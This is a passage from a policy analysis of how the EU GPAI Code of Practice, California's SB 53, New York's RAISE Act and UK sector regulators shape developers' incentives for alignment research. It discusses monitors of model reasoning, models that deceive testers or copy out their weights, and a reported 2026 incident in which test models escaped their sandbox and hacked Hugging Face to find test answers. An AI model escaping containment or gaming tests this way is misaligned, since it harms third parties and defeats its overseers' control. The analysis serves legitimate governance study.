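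Other examples would take serious research. One is a technique that gives "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which might mean showing that a model will disable its monitor less than once in a million tasks. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose model. Another is transparency into a model's chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before they answer. If that reasoning is legible and honest, a monitor can catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. The list also includes defences against a model that tries to subvert its other safeguards.

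These are only examples joined by "and/or", so a developer with good filters and well-tested refusals could meet the measure without working on legible reasoning or guarantees. The requirement to withstand attack is harder to avoid. If outsiders can get past the model's refusals in an afternoon, the developer has to find something better, whether or not it is on the list.

Security work is more routine, mostly encryption, access controls and background checks. It overlaps with alignment work where a developer has to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. The commitment exempts any model less capable than one that is already free to download. A company that hasn't signed the Code can therefore reduce the signatories' security duties by releasing a capable open model.

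### The justification in the model report

Before a release, the developer must send the AI Office a model report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain how the company decided to proceed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The last requirement is the most useful, and it comes close to the duty suggested earlier, to make a claim that an experiment could refute.

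Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because a monitor reads the model's reasoning and catches attempts at sabotage. This argument works only if the reasoning stays readable. If a new training method later turns the reasoning into shorthand that nobody can follow, the developer must update the report and finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The chapter also requires state-of-the-art tests of any safeguard the decision depends on, and these must cover the chance that the safeguard will become less effective.

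Measure 7.5 is much weaker on the same subject. It requires developers to provide information that helps the AI Office understand material changes in the risks, and cites less legible reasoning as an example. It does not forbid developers from making a model's reasoning less legible or require them to measure legibility. A developer whose safety argument never relied on reading the reasoning might only have to send the AI Office a paragraph about the change. That gives companies a reason to base the argument on something else, such as the model's limited abilities, and to stop investing in legibility if it reduces performance.

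The report must contain enough evidence for an outsider to question it. The developer has to include all relevant test results, describe how its staff ran the tests and supply at least five random samples from each test. An official with those samples can notice that a test was too easy, which a summary score would hide. The developer must also state the limitations of its safeguards. The chapter's example is that training a model on instances of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to detect.

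A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it must supply an interim report with the justification and any changes in the risk landscape, but this need not include the full test results. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before officials can check the justification against those results.

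### Staff, money and computing power

Most of the chapter covers what a developer does with its researchers, but Measure 8.2 requires management to oversee the allocation of suitable staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risks. It affects a company's research budget more directly than any other measure, but it sets no minimum and doesn't mention a share of spending.

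It also directs the resources to people assigned to manage risk, who may not be the people doing alignment research. The chapter suggests making a senior manager, such as the head of research, responsible for the risks from their part of the business, while a different executive monitors those risks. Unlike a compliance department, the head of research can get an experiment run, but they are usually also responsible for the next model's capabilities and may use the computing power for that instead.

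The European Commission's guidance so far concentrates on who should be responsible for what. Its October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. The report offers priorities for all three measures under the commitment, but gives a detailed checklist only for assigning responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification. It covers the measure on resources in less depth.

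Putting particular people in charge can help, as the American study of diversity measures found, but a developer can fill a checklist of roles in a few weeks without giving anyone more computing time. The AI Office could learn more by asking what share of computing power went to safety research in the past year and which proposed experiments the developer turned down. The model report already has to describe the resources of the evaluation teams, but not those of the researchers who work on making the model honest.

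The ninth commitment may create some unplanned work for researchers. If a model copies its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) out of the company's systems, the developer must report this within five days of learning that its model was involved. The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. Finding out why a model did something can be very direct alignment research, though a developer could finish the analysis faster by blaming operator error.

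### The relief for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can skip some duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code came out. It then doesn't have to get an independent external evaluation, give outside evaluators free access after release, publish a summary of the model report or provide six-monthly updates.

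To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't matter. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen, or know of any difference in the model's tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

Despite the name, a model doesn't qualify for the relief by being better aligned. Suppose a reference model deceives its testers in 10 of 1,000 trials. A new model with the same capabilities that also deceives them 10 times can qualify, but a much more capable model that deceives them only once can't. This is defensible, because a rare deception by a stronger model may do more harm, and a low count may only mean that the model has learned to recognise the tests. The relief also saves researchers from repeating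 work on minor variants. But it rewards developers for staying at an existing level of capability and gives them nothing for making their best model more honest.

### How the standard moves

The chapter's glossary defines best practice as the methods developers accept as the best at a given time, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A developer therefore can't defend an old test by pointing out that all its rivals use it.

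The state-of-the-art standard applies mainly to measurement, which covers evaluations, risk modelling and estimation, and tests of safeguards. The developer's safety framework must also meet it. The safeguards need only be "appropriate", although an introductory recital says this will often mean at least the state of the art. The Code therefore pushes developers harder to measure a model well than to improve it. That may be the right priority while measures of deception are so poor, but it means that training a model to be honest is subject only to the vaguer requirement to be "appropriate".

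Recital (f) is the only passage that deals directly with advancing the state of the art. In it, signatories recognise that the chapter "should encourage" them to do so, including with more precise methods, such as ones that reduce the danger of biological weapons without making the model less useful for medicine. But a recital guides interpretation and doesn't impose a duty, so a developer that keeps up with others' discoveries breaks no commitment if it makes none itself.

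The recital does offer a reward. If a developer can show that a more efficient method achieves equal or better safety, the method should count as an advance and be considered for wider adoption. The words "more efficient" could steer research towards getting the same result for less money, as the old American rule on scrubbers did. Cheaper safety is still useful, especially for smaller developers, but the largest unsolved problems may lie elsewhere.

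Under the rule, when a leading company publishes a better test for deception, the companies behind it can no longer justify using the old one, so good methods should spread faster than customers alone would spread them. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the taskforce's July 2026 meeting covered model safety. Such meetings could spread good methods, but they could also let companies agree among themselves which methods are too much trouble.

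Someone still has to determine what the state of the art is, the problem addressed in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026). GovAI found that even biological evaluations are hard to compare, because developers use different methods, baselines and formats. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act writes uncertainty about systemic risk into law without resolving it. If officials learn what counts as state of the art mainly from developers' reports, developers will largely define their own duty, as employers did under American discrimination law. The Code's chairs saw this danger and asked for a foresight unit in the AI Office, because no one there was responsible for tracking the frontier.

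### Why a leader might hold back or push ahead

A moving standard works differently for the leading company, because its own discoveries can raise its future duties. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A Soviet factory that beat its target one year got a higher target the next, so managers had reason not to beat it by much.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose finding a new test for sabotage would cost a developer €10 million, and the test would be worth €14 million to it in avoided failures and customers' trust. Without a rule, the developer gains €4 million and does the research. Now suppose the test becomes the state of the art, and the rule makes the developer run it on three later models that it wouldn't otherwise have used it on. If each run costs €2 million more than it's worth to the company, the €4 million gain becomes a €2 million loss, and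 the developer doesn't do the research.

But its rivals have to run the test as well. They may have less computing power or fewer people who understand the method, so it costs them more and delays their releases. If the leader gains €4 million in sales as a result, it comes out €2 million ahead and does the research after all. In general, it goes ahead if:

V + G > C + M

Here V is the method's value to the developer without any rule, G is the developer's gain from rivals' higher costs, C is the cost of the research, and M is the net cost of having to use the method later.

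Each effect also distorts which research developers choose. A developer worried about M will prefer methods that are cheap to repeat, while one seeking G will prefer methods that are expensive for everybody else. The second developer might choose a test that takes an enormous amount of computing even if a simple one would find the same flaws. Developers who haven't signed the Code face less of this pressure, but still some, because the Commission can compare their methods with the Code.

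A leading developer that fears the ratchet can also do the research without publishing it. It must describe the tests and safeguards it relies on to the AI Office, but confidentiality rules protect what it submits, and the Code lets it remove commercially sensitive material from public summaries. Rivals then don't learn from the research. A single company can't hold back the state of the art for long if universities or government institutes publish something better. They can do this for tests that work on openly available models, but almost no one outside the leading developers can do it for methods that require access to the internals of an unreleased model.

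Both effects depend on how quickly the AI Office notices a new method and starts to expect it from everyone. If that takes three years, the leader has little to fear or gain, and the laggards can wait. The ratchet is probably weak at present for that reason. Better enforcement would strengthen both the pull on laggards and the leader's reason to hold back, so the AI Office would have to offset the second. It could excuse a developer from some older test when the developer introduces a better one. That would reduce M and fit recital (f).

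### What would show which effect is stronger

It is too early to tell from results whether the rule leads developers to do alignment research or to produce paperwork. The AI Office could not enforce these duties until August 2026, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August. But research and paperwork would leave different evidence.

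If the ratchet dominates, leading developers will take longer to publish methods they already use internally. Developers will also replace specific promises with vaguer ones when they revise their frameworks. The AI Office can check for this because each revision must come with a log of changes. Companies may also run demanding tests on research models that never reach the market and leave those tests out of their reports on marketed models.

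If leaders mainly want to raise rivals' costs, they will publish readily and press the AI Office to write their own methods into guidance or the next version of the Code, which the Office must review at least every two years. The methods they promote will need resources that smaller companies lack. Smaller developers will release their models later in the EU than elsewhere, or not at all. If laggards were instead catching up, a new test would spread from one developer to most of the others within months, and the best safety teams would keep publishing.

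The Code applies the moving standard more firmly to evaluations than to safeguards, which allows a rough comparison. If the ratchet is strong, leaders' published work on evaluations should slow relative to their work on safeguards. But one field may be harder or more fashionable than the other, which could distort the comparison. A measure of spending or computing time would help, and the AI Office is better placed than anyone outside the companies to ask for one.

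### The duties for high-risk uses

The Act's other layer applies further down the chain, to whoever markets an AI system for a high-risk use and to the organisation that deploys it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the deployer must use the system as instructed and give competent people the authority to oversee it. A developer comes under these rules only if it sells such a system itself. Otherwise it encounters them when customers need information for their own files.

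Most of these duties start only in December 2027 or August 2028. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, the burden was heavier than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. The European Parliament's research service reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, which covers a company's procedures.

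Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the duties of general-purpose model developers weren't deferred. For 16 months, the AI Office can enforce rules against these developers while most of the high-risk rules for their customers are not in force. In the game with one developer and one customer, a floor on the developer alone raised safety, so the delay needn't weaken alignment work, though it does postpone any pressure that customers would have passed on to developers.

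That pressure may not be very useful when it comes. Some deployers must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using certain high-risk systems. They include public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm could result, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The AI Office is drafting a template for this assessment.

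A bank that fills this in honestly might decide to have a person review every refused loan, which would help some applicants. But it won't learn why the underlying model treats two similar applicants differently. The bank must also report the results to the national regulator, but it doesn't have to tell the company that trained the model.

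## US state laws that hold developers to plans they write themselves

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also requires developers to write a plan and follow it. Unlike the EU's Code, it doesn't measure the plan against the forefront of research, and developers decide what to commit to. The state can fine a developer for breaking its commitments or for making misleading statements about how well it has kept them.

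SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have required safety testing of some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A California Assembly committee described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch". New York and Illinois have since passed their own versions of the law.

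### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

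A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A coding model that falsely reports finishing its work falls far below this threshold.

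Each large developer must publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and security. The subjects also include an alignment problem, the risk that a model used inside the company evades human oversight. But the statute sets no thresholds and specifies no safeguards. It requires developers to describe their approach to outside assessment but doesn't clearly require the assessment itself.

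A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. It can include this in its system card, a document about the model's abilities and tests that many developers already publish. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Customers can't see internal use, and a company may have a powerful model writing its code for months before release. However, a developer that carries out fewer assessments has less to send.

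Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it.

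SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A developer can't retaliate against these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that it has broken the law, or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

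An engineer outside that group who sees colleagues skip a test the developer promised in its framework can still use California's general whistleblower law, because breaking the framework violates SB 53. If the developer never promised the test, the engineer probably has no violation to report.

The law could support research directly because it calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster whose aims include safe AI. The work depends on funding from the legislature.

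### Why a developer might prefer a vague promise

A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be liable for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to be careful about what they promise.

Suppose a developer is thinking of promising not to release a model until tests show that its monitor catches 95% of attempted sabotage. The promise is worth R to the company because it reassures customers and staff. There is a chance p that the monitor falls short when the model is otherwise ready. The company must then keep its promise, at a cost K in delay, or break it, at a cost L in penalties, legal fees and lost trust. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so the promise is worth making only if:

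R > p × min(K, L)

As an example with invented figures, say p is 20% and the delay would cost $30 million. With no law, breaking the promise costs $5 million in bad publicity, so the expected cost of making it is 20% of that, or $1 million. If a strict law raises the cost of breaking the promise to $40 million, the company would rather accept the delay, and the expected cost of making the promise rises to 20% of $30 million, or $6 million.

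| Value of the promise to the developer | No law | Strict law |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | Makes the promise, breaks it if the monitor falls short | Doesn't make the promise |
| $8 million | Makes the promise, breaks it if the monitor falls short | Makes the promise and keeps it |

The law also changes how much developers save by doing research. Suppose better monitoring would cut the chance of falling short of a promise from 20% to 10%. Under the strict law, a developer that keeps the promise in its plan would save $3 million on average, six times what it would save with no law. A developer that has dropped the promise saves nothing this way, since it can write that it uses "appropriate monitoring", which the attorney general would find very hard to disprove.

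SB 53's penalty is far smaller than the one in this example. If the law adds only $1 million to the cost of breaking the promise, the expected cost rises from $1 million to $1.2 million, and both developers behave as they would with no law. A lawsuit could cost a company much more than the fine, for instance in lost contracts, and one release could involve several violations. But if a developer fears only the fine, SB 53 gives it little reason to keep an expensive promise or to be vague.

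However, a stricter law could also make firm promises more valuable, because customers have more reason to believe a promise if the developer would be penalized for breaking it. This would help most if large customers compared frameworks before buying, but most customers probably don't have the patience to do that.

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. SB 53 allows revisions at any time, as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. On a literal reading, a company could drop the 95% promise on 1 March, release its model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. The explanation might embarrass the company, but the statute sets no standard for how good it must be.

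The state also has to find out that a developer has broken its plan before it can act. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the enacted law doesn't.

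A developer worried about enforcement will be most careful with its promises about documents, because anyone can check whether it published a report on time. Hardly anyone outside the company can check how hard its staff tried to make a model reveal a dangerous ability.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing it.

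OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company said a model needs the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work for a long time without supervision. But OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

Much alignment work depended on those three words. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had to have working safeguards against deception and sabotage before it could sell the model, which is about as strong a reason to do the research as a law can give. If OpenAI was right, it could wait until a model was both good at hacking and highly autonomous. The difference between the two readings should matter less as models become more autonomous, but until then it could affect several releases.

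OpenAI published its clarification in the report on the model in dispute. SB 53 required a justification if the clarification narrowed the framework's promise, but not if it only explained what the framework had always meant. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rule and was also the first to interpret it, much as employers' compliance staff were the first to interpret American discrimination law.

The Midas Project couldn't sue OpenAI itself, because SB 53 leaves that to the attorney general. A case would depend on who should bear the risk of unclear wording. The law's ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but its duty to follow the framework has no such exemption. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Doing the same with safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly, whereas accepting any plausible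 reading as a defence would give the most freedom to the developer with the least clear framework.

California could also reduce the ambiguity beforehand. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state has to make at the start.

### Whether the promises have become weaker

Developers appear to be retreating from their most burdensome promises. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A pause is about the most burdensome thing a developer can promise, so the calculation above predicts that a company would drop such a promise early.

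SB 53 may not be the reason. A developer in a close race has more to lose from pausing, so it would want to drop its promise to pause even without a law. The finding also covers only that kind of promise, and the companies that became vaguer about pausing could have become firmer about testing or security.

A developer can also make a weaker promise without acting less carefully. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after smaller work resumed, The Next Web reported.

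A fairer test of the law would compare each framework's versions before and after January 2026, counting the numerical thresholds, named tests and conditions for stopping a release. If SB 53 led developers to weaken their promises, those that an attorney general could easily prove broken should disappear faster than those that are equally burdensome to keep but hard to check. Both kinds should weaken at about the same rate if competition was the cause. The justifications that developers must now publish for changes would help distinguish the two explanations, even if companies rarely admit to dropping a promise because it was inconvenient.

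### A hack that developers didn't have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

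California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. No one had died or been injured. The law expressly excludes deception in a test designed to provoke deception. KQED reads this exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking. The harder problem is that the deception provision applies only if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and finding a software flaw isn't clearly deception.

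The framework could have covered what the incident rule missed. A developer that breaks its own framework is liable even if nobody gets hurt, so a firm promise to verify that test environments are isolated would have given California grounds to act. A promise of only "appropriate" isolation would have been much harder to enforce. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environments were isolated.

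OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes days later. OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Under its proposed definition of an incident, OpenAI would have to watch only for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. The definition would not cover a model that hid its abilities from OpenAI's own testers.

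The request fits the game described earlier, in which a legal minimum lets companies make promises they couldn't otherwise make. A Google DeepMind employee made a similar point to Business Insider, saying that only the leading companies are in a position to ease off and doubting that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. Asking for a rule after an embarrassing failure also helps a company's reputation. Both explanations could apply to OpenAI, which opposed the vetoed bill and didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

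In September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider a wider definition of incidents and independent verification of frameworks. The resulting recommendations go further. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for every developer and could order a dangerous model shut down. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations.

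These are only proposals. If California adopted them, a developer's plan would have to meet a state minimum, so the developer could no longer protect itself just by promising less. But officials would have to write that minimum, and they have no better measure of deception than developers do. They could start with things they can already inspect, such as whether a test environment is isolated.

### New York's version

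New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after negotiations that replaced much of its text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. The final law uses California's definition of covered models and identifies large developers by their revenue, so a company that spends heavily on training but earns little is exempt from the additional duties placed on large developers.

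New York's law is most clearly stricter than California's in its reporting deadline. Developers must report a qualifying incident within 72 hours, according to MoFo's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, while California usually allows 15 days. A company can rarely explain a model's behaviour in three days, so the first report will mostly describe what happened. The short deadline still gives developers a reason to monitor their models closely enough to provide that description. The deadline would help less if the few researchers investigating the incident had to stop to write the report.

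A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's law, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the office can make rules. California's emergency office runs the reporting system and can accept federal incident rules in place of the state's, but SB 53 doesn't give it a general power to specify what a framework must contain. If New York's office has that power, it could require developers to state which test would show that a safeguard had failed. This would do more to prevent vague promises than a higher fine, because a higher fine also gives developers more reason to keep their promises vague.

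The RAISE Act mixes the two regulatory designs. It is horizontal because it applies to developers whatever industry their customers are in, but New York has assigned it to a financial regulator. That department has experience examining reluctant companies, but it will have to hire people who can evaluate tests for sabotage.

Since the two laws are so similar, a developer can probably use largely the same framework for both. According to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the changes should make it somewhat easier to comply in several states. A shared framework reduces paperwork, but any weak promise in it would apply in both states.

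### State laws on particular uses

States also regulate how businesses use AI, but these laws apply to model developers less often. In September 2026 California banned employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that the law, SB 947, binds the employer. An employer can comply by having a manager review each decision, without asking why the model recommended firing someone.

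As first passed in 2024, Colorado's law on "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans, housing and medical care, covered the companies that build high-risk decision systems as well as the businesses that use them. It required both to take reasonable care against discrimination, and it required builders to tell their customers about the system's limits. A company that only supplied the underlying model would probably have avoided most of these duties. Colorado postponed the law before it took effect, and it has since become the "test case" in a court fight between the states and the federal government, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI*.

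California's new health-care rules divide responsibility similarly. Doctors must be free to use their own judgment when AI tools assist them. Developers of clinical decision tools must make a reasonable effort to limit "known or predictable bias" in the tools' use, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

A supplier that builds such a tool on someone else's model can test the tool on different groups of patients and adjust its instructions, but it can't retrain the model. The word "known" also gives the supplier a reason not to look too hard for bias, since it doesn't know about a bias it has never measured. The word "predictable" limits that excuse, particularly once researchers have published evidence of the same bias in similar tools.

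A law on a particular use applies to the model's developer when the developer sells the product itself. SB 1119, another California law from 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits and lets a child who suffers harm sue. A developer that runs its own companion chatbot can respond to a bad audit by changing the model, and might well do so, since filters can miss a harmful conversation that builds up over weeks. Such changes are alignment work, though limited to behaviour that an auditor of children's products would look for. None of these laws on particular uses gives a developer much reason to study whether its model would sabotage the company's own safety research.

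### Where federal pre-emption stands

These state laws will keep their force only if Congress doesn't pre-empt (override) them, and SB 53 provides that it won't apply where federal law does so. As of early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed a law overriding state AI rules in general. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the November midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

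In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. California's governor attacked it as a threat to laws that protect the public. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase the state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). An executive order can direct federal officials to challenge a state in court, but it can't repeal a state's statute.

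In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By August Congress was still deadlocked over AI. In late September, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

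OpenAI has a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws gradually become the national standard. Its head of global affairs wants a federal law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and suggested it would likely come in early 2027, when the new Congress arrives.

Uncertainty about whether the laws will survive should affect some kinds of compliance spending more than others. Suppose a filing system for state reports costs $2 million and would save a developer $3 million if the laws survive, but nothing if they don't. It's worth buying only if the laws have a better than two-in-three chance of surviving. Suppose also that a new sabotage test costs $10 million and is worth $9 million to the developer whatever happens, plus another $3 million if the laws survive. The test is justified if the laws have a one-in-three chance. On these invented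 figures, doubt about the laws discourages pure paperwork before it discourages research.

However, uncertainty about what Congress will do discourages research more than paperwork. A developer can wait for the outcome and still write its documents in a few weeks, but a research programme may need a year or more to produce a usable method. The effect is strongest for research on catastrophic risks, because customers pay little for it, so more of its value to the company depends on the law.

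Developers probably worry somewhat less about repeal because they face similar duties elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. A company that sells its models in Europe would still need one if California's law disappeared. Investing in compliance is riskier when only one state imposes the duty.

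GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the June draft of the federal bill would override state laws on AI development. Those probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, while many state laws on hiring, medicine and other uses of AI might survive. Unless the federal replacement put equally strong duties on developers, most of the remaining pressure on them would come through their customers.

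## UK sector regulators and the pressure that reaches developers through their customers

In Britain, regulatory pressure already reaches model developers mostly through their customers. No UK statute requires a developer to do alignment research or even to write a safety framework. Regulators instead set requirements for hospitals, banks and software suppliers, which may then use their contracts to make demands of the developer.

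### The five principles of 2023

A government white paper set out five principles for AI in March 2023: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (a way to challenge a decision and have it put right). Parliament never enacted them. Regulators are supposed to apply them when they interpret the laws they already enforce. The MHRA does this for medical devices, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for financial firms, Ofcom for online safety and the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data.

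A company that ignores a principle breaks the law only if it also violates another law. For example, an employer whose recruitment software rejects older candidates could be liable under the Equality Act, but not under the fairness principle. Regulators have no statutory duty to apply the principles either. Gikay, who prefers the UK's approach to the EU's, still complains in Brunel University London's *New study* that this "takes flexibility to the extreme", and wants a central authority to coordinate enforcement.

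### A diagnostic tool in a hospital

The MHRA opened the AI Airlock in 2024 so that manufacturers and regulators could work out together what evidence an AI medical device should need. It has studied, among other problems, how to keep a product built on a language model within the purpose its manufacturer declared.

Suppose a supplier sells hospitals a tool that writes up consultations and suggests diagnoses, intended only for adult patients. In testing, the tool also suggests diagnoses for children if a doctor asks. The MHRA requires the supplier, as the manufacturer, to show that the device is safe for its declared purpose. The hospital also makes demands of the supplier, because NHS safety standards require both of them to list the ways the software could harm patients and how they control each one. The supplier instructs the model to refuse questions about children and adds a filter.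 If the model still answers such questions in one test out of 200, the supplier can ask the model's developer for one that follows instructions more reliably.

That request has a good chance of succeeding, because many other customers want the same thing. A bank doesn't want its assistant to recommend shares, and a school doesn't want its tutor to write the essay. A developer that trains its model to respect such limits can sell the improvement to all of them. That training is alignment work, and sector rules probably increase the demand for it.

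Some of the supplier's other requests need no research. Its clinical evidence covers one version of the model, and the next version may behave differently, so it wants the developer to keep the old version available and give notice before retiring it. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have also had to monitor their devices more actively after sale and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. So if a note names the wrong drug, the supplier needs logs showing which version of the model wrote it and what input the model received.

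The Airlock works with makers of medical products, such as Philips. It can therefore find a weakness in a general-purpose model, but it can't make the model's developer act on it.

### A bank and its model supplier

Banks depend heavily on AI that somebody else built. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms, meaning the systems that matter most to the firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

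The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* cites the Bank's existing principles for managing the risk from models. Banks covered by these principles should list the models they use and have someone independent of the builders check them, including those they bought. Suppose a bank wants a language model to read customers' complaints and suggest compensation. Its checkers run the model on 5,000 old complaints and find that it suggests less money for people who write poor English. The bank can correct this by hiding the original wording from the model or having staff set the amounts. But it can't inspect the training that produced the bias, and it may not know whether the next update will bring the problem back.

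Financial firms have complained about this in the Bank of England's AI consortium, where industry members discuss the technology's risks. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that firms have limited visibility of a model's design and of changes in its performance, and that suppliers often make changes at short notice. Switching suppliers may not help much. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June describe a survey that members carried out in their own professional network, which suggested there were few alternatives.

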